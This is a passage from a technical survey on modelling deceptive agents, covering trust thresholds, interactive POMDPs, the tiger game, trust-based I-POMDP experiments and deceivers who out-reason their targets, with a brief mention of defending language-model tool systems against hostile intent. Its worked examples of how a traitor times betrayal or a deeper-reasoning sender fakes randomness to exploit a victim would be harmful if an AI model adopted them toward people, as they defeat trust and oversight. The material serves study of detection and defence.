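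An alternative is to keep the stakes level. Axelrod suggests in a note that treaties on withdrawing troops or reducing arms can proceed in stages of roughly equal importance, so that no stage is worth breaking the treaty for. Level stakes help against an agent that would lose something by betraying. If it earns a share m of a constant stake each time it cooperates, it can expect m/(1 − d) times the stake by cooperating forever, compared with one whole stake by betraying. It stays honest if m is greater than 1 − d, or 10 per cent when d is 0.9. With the random stakes used earlier, it needed 18 per cent. A pure thief gains nothing by cooperating, so level stakes make it strike sooner. This is why Axelrod and Iliev advise their attackers to strike immediately when the stakes are constant.

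A defender can also make waiting riskier. Suppose that inspections have a 10 per cent chance of exposing a hidden traitor after each round in which it cooperates. A traitor with d at 0.99 then has an effective d of 0.89, and its threshold drops from 0.87 to 0.61. It strikes earlier and for less, and it has about a 14 per cent chance of being caught before it strikes. The defender's expected loss falls by about a quarter, from 0.93 to 0.70. Inspections work on a spy with a hidden transmitter or a program with malicious code. They do little against the seller, because there is nothing to find until he decides not to post a parcel.

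Decoys are more useful against the dishonest seller. A marketplace can order laptops from its own sellers under false names, so buyers don't have to risk $1,000 of their own to test a stranger. If a third of the deals at every price are decoys and he cannot recognise them, stealing now and stealing later both become worth a third less to him. His threshold for stealing therefore stays the same, but one time in three he exposes himself without robbing anyone. The decoys have to cover the whole range of prices, because if the marketplace tests only its most expensive listings, he can steal from buyers of slightly cheaper ones.

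## Reasoning about what another agent has seen and believes

Decoy orders stop working once a seller can recognise them. Suppose a seller plans to take buyers' money without shipping their goods, but reads on a forum that the marketplace's inspectors place decoy orders from a certain address. When an order for a laptop comes from that address, he ships it. Another seller with the same plan, who has not read the forum, keeps the money. However, if the first seller thinks the marketplace has read the forum too, he expects it to have changed the address, so he assumes the order is real and keeps the money.

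The seller's goal is the same in every case, so a marketplace could not predict his behaviour from the goal alone. It would also need to know what he had seen and what he thought the marketplace knew about it.

### A tiger behind one of two doors

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrated the POMDP with a game that researchers later extended to study this problem. A player faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The player loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and gains 10 for opening the other. Instead of opening a door, the player can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger's growl, which seems to come from the correct side 85 per cent of the time.

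If the tiger is on the left with probability p, opening the right door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) points on average. On the last turn, this is better than losing a point to listen if p exceeds 0.9. One growl from the left raises p from 0.5 to 0.85, which is not enough, but a second raises it to 0.97.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) adds a rival who plays at the same doors. He hears growls of his own, and his actions don't directly affect the observer's score. But whenever either player opens a door, the tiger's position is reset at random for the next turn. A player who listens also hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence, and 90 per cent of the time this correctly indicates what the other player did. If the rival has opened a door, the growls the observer heard before then no longer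 help her locate the tiger, and whether he has opened one depends on what he has heard.

An ordinary POMDP can model the rival only as noise, for example as a 10 per cent chance per turn that he opens each door. After two growls from the left, the observer is then 95 per cent sure that the tiger is there, instead of 97, because it may have moved between growls. The 10 per cent stays fixed however long she watches him, even though he is far more likely to open a door after two matching growls than after one.

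### Putting the other agent inside the state

The I-POMDP replaces this noise with models of the other agent. It keeps the six parts of a POMDP, all from one agent's point of view. The set Ω of observations stays as it was, and the other five change:

- a set IS of interactive states, each of which pairs a state of the world with a model of the other agent;
- a set A of joint actions, one action for each agent;
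- a transition function T(s, a, s′), which now depends on what both agents do;
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), which also depends on both agents' actions;
- a reward function R, which may depend on the interactive state and on both actions.

An intentional model is a type in Harsanyi's sense. It consists of the other agent's belief and its frame, which covers its possible actions, its sensors, its rewards, how it thinks the world works and how far ahead it plans. Under this model, the agent chooses the best action given its belief. Simpler models, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call subintentional, contain no beliefs or goals. In one, every action is equally likely, and in another, actions occur with fixed frequencies that the observer estimates by counting. These may suit a random agent better than an intentional model does.

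Two further assumptions are that no agent can observe another's model directly, and that an agent can change another's model only by changing something the other can observe. A deceiver therefore has to influence its target's beliefs through the evidence the target sees, as the sneaky seller can by sending a buyer phone cases.

The other agent's belief may include a model of the observer, which brings back the regress that Harsanyi faced. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop it by building the models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats other agents as noise, so it solves an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent can also model level-1 agents, and so on. If a marketplace changes its address because sellers may know the old one, it is reasoning at level 1, and a seller who expects the change is reasoning at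 level 2. An agent may fail to predict an opponent who reasons at a higher level than it does.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the observer knows that her rival starts with no idea where the tiger is, takes no account of her, and opens a door as soon as he is more than 90 per cent sure. She has no idea where the tiger is either. She listens and hears a growl from the left but no creak.

She begins by predicting what he did. Opening a door when he is only 50 per cent sure which door is right would lose him 45 points on average, so he must have listened. If she had several models of him, she would make a prediction from each and weight it by that model's probability.

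She then accounts for her own observation. The growl makes it 85 per cent likely that the tiger is on the left. The silence gives her no new information, because she was already certain that he would listen.

Finally, she updates his belief. She did not hear his growl, so she has to consider both possibilities:

| Tiger | Growl he heard | His belief that the tiger is on the left | Her probability for this case |
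|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 85% | 72.25% |
| Left | Right | 15% | 12.75% |
| Right | Left | 85% | 2.25% |
| Right | Right | 15% | 12.75% |

The four rows together make up her new belief. She assigns a probability of 85 per cent to the tiger being on the left, and 74.5 per cent to her rival thinking it is on the left.

With s and m for the old state and model, and i and j for the observer and her rival, the same calculation in symbols is:

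b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) × P(aⱼ | m) × T(s, a, s′) × Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) × Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ)

The sum covers every old state and model, and every action aⱼ and observation oⱼ of the rival that would turn model m into m′.

If both players listen again and she hears the same thing, there is a 70 per cent chance that he has now heard two growls from the left and is about to open the right door, and a 4 per cent chance that he is about to open the left one. Otherwise he has heard one growl from each side and will keep listening. If she then listens once more and hears a creak from the right, she can be about 98 per cent sure that he opened a door. Her confidence that the tiger is on the left therefore drops from 97 per cent to about 51, before she takes the new growl into account. An observer who assumed a fixed 10 per cent chance for each door would be only 70 per cent sure that he had opened one.

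Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared an observer who has a model of the rival with one who does not, in short games where neither starts with any knowledge of what the rival believes. The two do equally well in one-turn games. The observer with the model does better over two turns, and her advantage grows over three.

No agent in the tiger game gains by misleading another, but the method extends to agents who do. A marketplace could include a model of a seller who wants money, knows that buyers read his ratings and plans several months ahead. By solving that seller's decision problem, it could predict the stolen laptops before he listed any. The marketplace still could not tell from the update whether it was dealing with such a seller, because each delivered phone case would keep its likelihood ratio of 1. Seymour and Peterson add estimates of trustworthiness to this framework.

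### The cost of nesting

If an agent considers M models at each level, solving an I-POMDP at level l takes about as much work as solving Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs. Solving even one of these is PSPACE-hard when the number of turns is fixed, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. When the number of turns is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

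One shortcut, from *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014), is to sample a limited number of states and models from the observer's belief, then sample the beliefs inside those models, level by level. This reduces the number of beliefs to track but not the number of plans to compare.

Another approach is to start with a few models and keep only those the other agent could reach within a fixed number of steps, as Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2020) do in *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent*. The set can still grow quickly. Their network intruder can make 48 different observations, so a single model of the intruder could branch into as many as 110,592 models after three steps.

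### Learning a policy from its traces

Someone has to write down an I-POMDP's candidate models of the other agent. Researchers would prefer a method that learns how that agent's actions depend on what it has observed. Albrecht and Stone call this policy reconstruction and list doing it under partial observation among nine open problems.

Ideally, the observer would have a long record of what the other agent saw and what it did next. In many settings she has neither. Her rival in the tiger game has three possible actions, and each turn can give him any of six observations, because there are two growls and three signals about the doors. The number of histories she may have to consider depends on how much she can see:

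| What she can see of her rival | Possible histories after 3 turns | After 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| His actions and his observations | 1 | 1 |
| Only his actions | 216 | 60 million |
| Neither | 5,832 | 3.6 trillion |

Most of these histories are very unlikely, and some have the same effect on his belief. Hearing left then right takes him back to 50 per cent, as does hearing right then left, so she could treat the two as one. But she can merge histories only if she knows how he interprets them, which is part of what she is trying to learn.

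If she ignores his observations and only counts his actions over many games, she will find that he opens each door about equally often. He will seem to choose at random, although every choice follows from what he heard.

She also faces a circular problem. To decide whether a faint creak was a door, she needs to know how likely he was to open one, but she can learn that only from turns on which she knows what he did. A standard technique, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess about the missing facts, fits a policy to that guess, uses the policy to improve the guess, and repeats. Albrecht and Stone report that Mealing and Shapiro used it to infer a player's position in games with hidden information. In robot soccer, Ledezma and colleagues used recordings of past matches to train one program to infer a robot's action from two successive states of the field, and another to predict its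 next action. Albrecht and Stone's survey leaves out the large body of research on recognising actions, and assumes that the observer has some way to identify them.

Better inference would not help an observer when a concealer prevents the events that would reveal his intentions. For example, the observer wants to know what the concealer does when somebody orders a laptop, but the concealer has made sure that nobody has ordered one yet.

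### What researchers assume instead

Researchers often assume that they know the sensor model, meaning the probability of each observation in each situation. This assumption is reasonable in poker, where the rules specify who sees which cards, but harder to defend in a marketplace. Suppose 5 per cent of a seller's parcels fail to arrive. He may be honest and use a carrier that loses 5 per cent of parcels, or he may keep about 4 per cent of the goods himself and use a carrier that loses 1 per cent. If the marketplace doesn't know the carrier's loss rate, it can't distinguish between these explanations, however many parcels he sends.

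The I-POMDP also requires a model of the other agent's sensors. In the tiger game, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that the observer knows everything about her rival except his beliefs. Suppose she thinks that he hears as badly as she does, when he actually hears correctly 99 per cent of the time. After hearing one growl from the left, he opens the right door. She hears the creak, but her model gives this action a probability of zero, so she concludes that she misheard and that the tiger has not moved. Albrecht and Stone mention an extension by Ng and colleagues in which agents are also uncertain about sensors and about how the world changes, which makes the calculation even more complex.

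Researchers also tend to assume that the list of types contains the right one, or something close to it. The observer could guard against a missing type by adding a model in which her rival acts at random. If she gave this model a probability of 1 per cent, the unexpected creak would raise it to about 6 per cent, and further surprises would raise it more. Like anomaly detection, this could warn her that he is not the type she assumed, but it would not tell her what he will do next.

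The third common assumption is a shared prior, as in Harsanyi's lottery. Albrecht and Stone consider this rather impractical for an agent that has to deal with strangers. An I-POMDP lets each agent have its own prior, but the observer still has to assume one for her rival, as she did when she assumed he started at 50 per cent.

### Learning from one's own observations

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to model another agent without modelling its sensors. Their method, LIAM, trains two neural networks: an encoder that turns everything the agent has seen and done so far into a short list of numbers, and a decoder that tries to work out from these numbers what the other agent is seeing and doing at that moment. Training reduces the decoder's errors, so the encoder learns to pick out whatever in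 the agent's own experience is informative about the other agent. After training, the researchers discard the decoder, and the agent chooses its actions using its latest observation and the encoder's numbers.

One of the three games used to test LIAM shows why this might help. Three predators chase a prey that sees only what is near it. A predator that catches the prey alone loses a point and the prey gains one, but if two or more catch it together, they gain a point and the prey loses one. The prey therefore has to account for predators it cannot see. In each game, the other agents followed one of ten fixed policies, and the learning agent did not know which. With LIAM, it generally scored higher than an agent trained the same way without LIAM. In some cases it did about as well as an agent that had access to everything the other agents saw and did.

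The method needs other agents' real observations and actions only during training, when the decoder learns from them, but a fraudster is unlikely to supply them. The tests also used the same policies as training, and none of them changed during a game. At the start of a game, the encoder's output reflects an average over the possible agents, and it becomes more specific as evidence arrives. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) examines when such models help agents with partial observations.

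### A logic of trust

Programmers sometimes prove that software meets its specification by model checking, in which a program tests whether a statement is true of a mathematical model of the system. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) extends model checking to statements about trust, such as "Alice will eventually trust Bob with probability at least 0.9 to complete the task".

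Their logic separates competence trust, the belief that an agent can do something, from disposition trust, the belief that it is willing to. A trust rating mixes the two, even though a seller with a broken label printer lacks competence, while the sneaky seller is able but unwilling.

In their example, Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn their $15 into $40, and then either split it equally or keep it all. If Bob is purely selfish, he will keep it all, so Alice should not invest. The logic allows Bob to have other motives by giving each agent goals and an intention that may change. A preference function represents how likely Alice thinks each of Bob's possible goals and intentions is. If her opinion implies that he will share with probability q, she can expect 20q dollars from investing, which is more than the $10 she would otherwise keep when q is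 above one half.

Huang and colleagues prove that the general model-checking problem is undecidable, because an agent's beliefs depend on the whole history of events and the histories branch without end. They also identify restrictions on the logic and the system that make the problem decidable, and in some cases tractable. Someone must still supply the preference functions. The program can work out what follows from Alice's opinion of Bob, but if that opinion is wrong, the program's answer will be wrong too.

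### Hiding a coarse map

In *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025), the defender knows the attacker's goal but not how the attacker represents the world. The attacker crosses a grid towards a target using a map that is detailed in some places and coarse in others. Where the map is coarse, the attacker has to follow the same rule in every square of a large block, so it cannot steer precisely around obstacles. One type of attacker has a map that is detailed near the start, and the other type's map is detailed near the target. The defender watches six moves and then puts up one of two barriers.

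Each barrier works well against one type. The table gives the attacker's expected score from that point on, and a higher score means the attacker reaches the target sooner.

| Attacker's map and route | Barrier 1 | Barrier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed near the start, on a route only this type takes | −0.670 | 0.321 |
| Detailed near the start, on the route both types take | −0.800 | 0.093 |
| Detailed near the target, on the route both types take | 0.095 | −0.225 |

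If both types are equally likely, the attacker that knows the area near the start should take the shared route about 36 per cent of the time. When the defender sees an attacker on that route, her probability that it is this type falls from 50 to 26 per cent. At that belief the two barriers are equally good, and she chooses between them at random. Over the whole game, the attackers average −0.841, compared with −0.978 if she knew their type from the beginning. This is another case of the partial revelation that Aumann and Maschler studied.

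More imitation would be worse for the attackers. If both types always took the shared route, the defender would still consider them equally likely, always choose barrier 1, and limit them to about −0.88. The best amount of imitation also depends on the prior. When 80 per cent of attackers have the map detailed near the start, those attackers should take the shared route only 9 per cent of the time, which again brings the defender's belief to 26 per cent. When only 20 per cent have it, both types always take the shared route and the defender always chooses barrier 2.

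In the calculation, the attacker hides its limitation only as far as this improves its score, but the result relies on most of the usual assumptions. The defender sees every move and knows both maps, their odds and the attacker's strategy. Guan and colleagues leave generating the types and the prior, instead of assuming them, to future work. A defender that considered only the map detailed near the target would always put up barrier 2. An attacker with the other map could then take its own route openly and score 0.321 from that point instead of −0.670.

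## A decision model built for sneaky agents

An agent can exploit a defender if its type is not among the types she considers. Seymour and Peterson therefore include the sneaky agent from the start. Their trust-based I-POMDP (TI-POMDP) gives every agent a hidden trust level that affects what it wants and may change without warning.

### What trust adds to the I-POMDP

A trust level, written τ, can be a simple yes or no, or a list with an entry for each kind of task. The most useful form for a sneaky agent is a threshold: an agent at level 6 cooperates until the stakes reach level 6, then betrays. The TI-POMDP makes three changes to the I-POMDP:

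- The interactive states include trust levels. Each state contains the agent's own τ, and each model of another agent contains an estimate of that agent's τ. The model predicts actions from the trust level as well as from past observations, so a seller with a given history may deliver a laptop at one level and steal the money at another.
- The reward function R depends on τ. A trustworthy agent gains by cooperating and an untrustworthy one by undermining the others. In the simplest version, their rewards are opposites.
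- A new part, Θ, gives the probability that an agent moves from one trust level to another, whatever the cause.

Seymour and Peterson point out that an ordinary I-POMDP is a TI-POMDP in which trust levels never change. But a modeller could build a TI-POMDP from an ordinary I-POMDP by treating trust levels as part of the state of the world and their changes as part of the transition function T. The TI-POMDP is therefore mainly a proposal about what to include in the model.

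### Judging a surprise

The observer doesn't change her trust rating of the other agent as long as it does what she expected. If it surprises her and trust is a simple yes or no, she reverses the rating, so a trusted agent becomes untrusted and vice versa.

With more than two levels, she has to work out whether to raise or lower τ. She goes back to the belief she held before the surprise and runs the update twice more, once assuming that the agent is trustworthy and once assuming that it is not. She then compares the predictions from both runs and from her original model with what she observed. She raises τ if the run that assumed trustworthiness fits best, and lowers it if the other run does.

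The table shows how probable each event in the marketplace is under the three models. It uses the earlier delivery rates and a buyer who thinks the seller is equally likely to be honest or sneaky.

| Event | Good faith | Original model | Bad faith | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop arrives | 97% | 53.5% | 10% | Rises |
| Laptop goes missing | 3% | 46.5% | 90% | Falls |
| Phone case arrives | 97% | 97% | 97% | No change |
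| Phone case goes missing | 3% | 3% | 3% | No change |

A trusted seller would be condemned under the yes-or-no rule for losing one phone case, because the loss is unexpected. Comparing good and bad faith avoids this, because a sneaky seller is no more likely to lose a phone case than an honest one.

This procedure in effect calculates a likelihood ratio and uses only whether it is above or below 1. A missing laptop is 30 times as probable if the seller is sneaky, but an event only 1.1 times as probable would also lower τ. Seymour and Peterson ask how far τ should move but give no rule.

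### The growth in states

An agent in a group of n has to rate everyone, including itself, which makes n ratings. It also has to estimate how each of the other n − 1 agents rates everyone but itself, which adds (n − 1)² more. These estimates matter because an agent that trusts both of its partners may still do better to avoid a joint task if it thinks that one of them distrusts the other. With m possible trust levels, the number of states grows by a factor of:

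m^(n + (n − 1)²)

For two agents and three levels, this is 3³, or 27.

| Agents | Ratings | Growth with 2 levels | Growth with 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 27 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 13 | 8,192 | 1.6 million |
| 5 | 21 | 2.1 million | 10.5 billion |

An I-POMDP is already very hard to solve, so an exact solution is out of reach for all but the smallest groups.

### Keeping trust inside the belief or beside it

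The conference paper treats trust as another hidden part of the state. Seymour's (2009) master's thesis, *The Trust-based Interactive Partially Observable Markov Decision Process*, formally keeps trust in the state but updates it separately. After each action, an agent first adjusts its trust ratings, then updates its belief about everything else, taking the new ratings as given.

Seymour has two practical reasons for this. Designers can replace the trust ratings with another kind, such as a reputation system, without changing the rest of the model. The agent also avoids calculating a probability for every combination of ratings, which saves a lot of computation. However, the agent can't represent uncertainty about trust. It can record that a partner's threshold is 6, but not that it is probably 6 and possibly 3.

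He also argues that keeping trust inside the belief can make agents uncooperative. In his example, an agent is 90 per cent sure that its partner is trustworthy. Successful cooperation pays 10, working alone pays 1, and being betrayed costs 100. The expected payoff from cooperating is:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1

The agent therefore works alone. This is the right decision on these numbers, although Seymour presents it as a breakdown of trust, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 outweighs a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10. Cooperation becomes worthwhile only when the agent is more than 91.8 per cent sure that the other agent is trustworthy. An agent that treated 90 per cent as certainty and cooperated would earn 2 less per task on average. The belief update is working properly, so a designer who wants more cooperation should change the payoffs. Reducing the loss from betrayal to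 less than 80 would be enough.

Seymour also says that the agent would always work alone, but this need not be true if the agent plans ahead. Suppose there are two tasks and an untrustworthy partner betrays at the first opportunity. If the agent cooperates on the first task, it learns whether its partner is trustworthy, and can work alone on the second if not. Its expected total is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−100 + 1), or 8.1, compared with 2 for working alone twice. A sneaky partner would spoil this plan by cooperating on the first task. The agent would then still be only 90 per cent sure that its partner is trustworthy, and should work alone on the second.

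Later experiments also suggest that an agent can include another agent's reliability in its belief without becoming uncooperative. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) study an agent that receives suggestions from an adviser of unknown quality. They add five possible types of adviser to the hidden state, from one that suggests actions at random to one that nearly always suggests the best one. The state space becomes only five times as large because the agent does not model what the adviser thinks of it.

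In one test, a game about collecting rock samples, an agent without advice scored 21.6. When the adviser was poor, an agent that assumed it was excellent scored 15.0. An agent that learned the adviser's quality scored 23.6, the same as one that knew it in advance. Allowing for a 5 per cent chance at each step that the adviser had changed lowered this score only to 23.3. These advisers are fallible, but they share the agent's goal, and none of the five types gives bad advice on purpose.

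*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen et al., 2018) also puts trust in the hidden state of a POMDP, but it models a person's trust in a robot. *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (2026) puts hostile intent in the hidden state, to protect language-model systems that retrieve documents and use tools. These systems have too many possible states for an exact belief, so the defending agent keeps a structured written description of its suspicions and uses it to decide whether to approve a step, mitigate its risks or refuse it. Removing this description weakened the defence by 26.4 percentage points.

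### The Cooperative Tiger Game

Seymour and Peterson tested the TI-POMDP on a version of the tiger game in which two players must open the prize door together. Each time they succeed, the next prize doubles. Before each turn they agree on what to do, but the agreement is not binding. A traitor can agree to open the prize door and then open the tiger's door instead. The traitor then earns twice the prize, and its partner receives a penalty. A player who expects this can reset the prize to its starting value.

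Each player has one of ten trust levels, which determine how many times it will cooperate before it betrays. In most runs, a player's level had a 5 per cent chance of changing to any of the others. A player that has been betrayed refuses to let the prize again reach the value at which it was betrayed. If the traitor later becomes trustworthy, it can redeem itself by announcing that it will open a door before it has listened for the tiger, which is certain to bring a penalty. This is convincing only if the penalty exceeds what the traitor could gain from another betrayal.

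Seymour and Peterson compared the TI-POMDP with an ordinary I-POMDP and with their fading trust vector. Players using each method played 100 series of 50 games, looking ten games ahead. The table gives rewards relative to the TI-POMDP's average.

| | TI-POMDP | I-POMDP | Trust vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Average gap between the two players | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
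| Cooperation | 79.5% | 70.0% | 73.1% |
| Betrayal | 7.4% | 14.6% | 3.1% |
| Redemption | 10.1% | 15.4% | 2.4% |
| Reset | 3.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% |

The trust vector's frequent resets kept betrayals down, but also meant players seldom had much to share. That caution might work better where betrayal does more harm than it did in this game.

The ordinary I-POMDP was a weak baseline. Its players never used the reset, although it is the obvious defence against a partner who might turn against them. An I-POMDP that included changing trust levels in its state could also have used the reset, and might have matched the TI-POMDP.

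The figures also don't measure how much an honest player loses to a sneaky one. Both players in a game used the same method, and either could turn traitor, so the average reward includes what traitors gained. An experiment meant to help defenders would keep one player honest and report only that player's score.

When Seymour repeated the comparison in his thesis, he gave the trust vector a memory of five actions. Players using it betrayed each other 5.3 per cent of the time, reset the prize 22.9 per cent of the time and earned 0.83. The TI-POMDP still did better, but the trust vector's advantage in avoiding betrayal was smaller.

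The TI-POMDP performed fairly well with less stable partners. When the chance of a change in trust level rose from 5 to 20 per cent, cooperation fell from 79.5 to 74.7 per cent and betrayals rose from 7.4 to 9.4 per cent. Players cooperated reliably for the first three games after a reset but rarely got past five games.

The agents had trouble when a partner's threshold dropped. Suppose two players have cooperated five times when one player's threshold falls to three. The stakes are already above three, so that player betrays the other in the sixth game. The victim concludes that the threshold is six and treats its partner as safe again after the prize resets. The partner then betrays it in the third game after the reset.

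A player who kept a probability for every possible threshold would be less confident. If all ten thresholds were equally likely at the start and each had a 5 per cent chance of changing before every game, the betrayal in the sixth game would leave a one in eight chance that the threshold was now below six. The players in the experiment could not take this chance into account, because they compared the current stakes with a single estimate of their partner's trust level. In this respect, the conference paper's experiment was closer to the thesis than the paper's description of the model suggests.

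### The Defender simulation

In the thesis, Seymour also tested groups of three to five agents defending a building. A controller assigns a random team to each attacker, which starts with a strength of 100. The team members act repeatedly until the attacker's strength reaches zero. The stakes, t, rise after the agents cooperate successfully.

| Action | Effect on the attacker's strength | Payoff |
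|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −25 | 10t² if the whole team helps, −100 if anyone betrays |
| Work alone | −25 | −1 |
| Betray | +15 | 10t² if all teammates cooperate, −100 if another agent also betrays |
| Conceal | −0.1 | −1 |

A fifth action, redeeming oneself, has the same effect as cooperating. Team members always see who betrayed them, but agents outside the team see a betrayal only half the time. Outside agents also cannot tell an agent that is hiding its disloyalty from one that is working alone.

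Seymour varied the probability that an agent would become less or more trustworthy after an action, and measured average rewards over 50 attackers. He ran the TI-POMDP with agents that looked five actions ahead and with agents that considered only the next one.

| Probability of a change in trust | TI-POMDP, five actions ahead | TI-POMDP, next action only | Trust vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,667.0 | −57.3 | −136.4 |
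| 0.3 | 1,111.7 | 124.5 | 73.6 |
| 0.5 | 688.0 | 218.8 | 143.8 |
| Average | 1,156 | 95 | 27 |

According to Seymour, agents using the TI-POMDP earned 3.8 times the average reward of agents using the trust vector, but the averages in the table differ by a factor of about 43. His figure probably comes from the last of the three settings, where the difference between 688.0 and 143.8 is 3.8 times the smaller number. No single ratio summarises the results well, since the trust vector's reward was negative in the first setting.

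Most of the TI-POMDP's advantage came from planning further ahead. When it considered only the next action, it beat the trust vector by 68 points on average. Looking five actions ahead added another 1,060 points, or about 94 per cent of the total advantage. Seymour matched this look-ahead with a trust vector that remembered the last five actions, so he was largely comparing planning with memory. The experiment is good evidence for planning, but it provides little evidence on whether the TI-POMDP tracks trust better.

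Planning did provide one useful defence against sneaky agents. The agents learned their policies from simulated runs, so an agent could learn to work alone at stakes where betrayals were common, even when it trusted its teammates. A laptop buyer could similarly insist on escrow for every expensive purchase, however good the seller's record. This doesn't require any evidence about the particular seller, so he can't get around it by building a good record on phone cases.

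When the probability of a change was 0.1, agents using the TI-POMDP with the longer look-ahead attempted 15.9 betrayals per 50 attackers, and about 13 succeeded. With the trust vector, they attempted 42.0 and about 27 succeeded. The traitors were using the TI-POMDP too and chose their moments more carefully, so the drop doesn't show that honest agents became better at spotting them. The traitors' success rate rose from 63 to 80 per cent. Seymour counts a successful betrayal as a good decision by the traitor, which fits his reward function but not the defender's interests.

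Betrayals were most common when agents had a 15 to 30 per cent chance of becoming less trustworthy. Above that range, so many agents were corrupt that few trusted each other enough to make betrayal worthwhile. In a test with a 99 per cent chance of corruption and a 1 per cent chance of redemption, the agents stopped both cooperating and betraying, and their average reward was −2,573.

The groups were kept small because the number of states grows quickly with the number of agents. With two trust levels, going from four agents to five multiplies the combinations of ratings by 256, and the time needed to learn a policy rose steeply. The running time grew only in proportion to the number of agents once they had a policy or if they simply followed their current ratings.

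### Traitors outside the model

These experiments assume that every agent uses the same framework, that no agents collude, and that a betrayal is obvious to its victims, so they don't cover the more resourceful traitors that a defender might meet. Seymour suggests relaxing several of these assumptions, for instance by letting rogue agents cooperate to raise their ratings or assign false tasks.

He also proposes letting untrustworthy agents cooperate, which they cannot do in the Defender simulation. There, an agent whose threshold is above the current stakes counts as trustworthy and behaves that way. Once the stakes reach its threshold, it can only betray or conceal, so it never behaves well to cover for a later betrayal. Its threshold is also random. A patient thief in the Cooperative Tiger Game, who gains by waiting while the prize doubles, might also pay the penalty for redemption whenever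 he expected to steal more than the penalty.

The model attracted some attention, but apparently no one has independently replicated it. Its creators published another conference paper in the same year, *A Trust-Based Multiagent System* (Seymour and Peterson, 2009). *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs* (Sonu and Doshi, 2012) lists trust levels for defence simulations among the applications of the I-POMDP, but the paper is about solving I-POMDPs faster.

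*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) studies adversaries that do collude and know how the planner works. A central server assigns passengers to a fleet of autonomous taxis, and hostile taxis report false positions to be assigned passengers whom they never pick up. They coordinate their reports and lie only by limited distances to avoid detection. As in Seymour's thesis, a separate monitor assesses trust, and the planner ignores the taxis that the monitor identifies as hostile. The monitor combines evidence about reported positions with evidence about completed pickups, because small lies about position can be hard to detect.

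In tests using taxi demand from San Francisco and real data on GPS spoofing, undetected adversaries could make planning ahead perform worse than the simpler rule it was meant to improve. The planner simulated pickups that would never happen, so it misjudged which assignments were best. Removing the hostile taxis restored its advantage. The Defender simulation may have the same weakness, because almost all of its benefit came from planning ahead with agents that followed the model's rules. The hostile taxis are easier to catch than a sneaky agent, though, because they never complete a job.

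## Deceivers who reason more deeply than their targets

Every agent in Seymour's experiments used the same model, so no traitor could simulate its victims more deeply than they could simulate it. A fraudster may reason more deeply than a buyer if he can work out what she will believe after each sale and she does not know he is doing so.

An agent's depth of mentalising is how many layers of "she believes that I believe" it can represent. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) counts depth from −1. At depth −1, an agent reacts to events without modelling anyone. At depth 0, it models others as depth −1 and infers what they want from what they do. At depth 1, it models others as depth 0, so it can predict how its own actions will change their beliefs. At depth 2, it expects others to try to predict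 how their actions will change its beliefs. Depth 0 corresponds roughly to level 1 of the I-POMDP.

### An opponent missing from the list

An agent of depth k models only opponents of depth k − 1. It cannot add a deeper opponent, because to predict an opponent of depth k + 1, it would have to simulate everything that opponent simulates, including the agent itself. The simulated agent would have to contain the opponent again, and so on without end. The I-POMDP avoids this regress by building its models from the bottom up.

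Bayes' rule only compares the types of agent the victim is considering. It can even help the deceiver, who can compute the victim's update and choose the actions that make a harmless type look most likely.

### A generous first offer

Alon and colleagues show this in the iterated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. If it refuses, neither gets anything.

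A receiver at depth 0 expects one of three simple senders. One makes random offers and ignores the responses. The other two are threshold senders, which want to keep at least 0.1 and 0.5 of the money, respectively. They start by offering almost nothing, then offer more after a refusal and less after an acceptance. The receiver should refuse a threshold sender's offers until they stop rising, but accept a random sender's offers, because refusing would not improve the next one.

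A sender at depth 1 can simulate this reasoning, so it pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a threshold sender would be unlikely to make, then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting the lower offers.

The first offer does not have to be very generous. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on this game, uses threshold senders that almost always make the offer that pays them best. With offers in tenths, the paper's settings imply that such a sender opens with 0.1 about once in 22,000 games, while a random sender does so once in 11. An opening offer of 0.1 is therefore about 2,000 times as probable from the random sender. In the paper's simulations, the deceptive sender opened with offers between 0.1 and 0.4.

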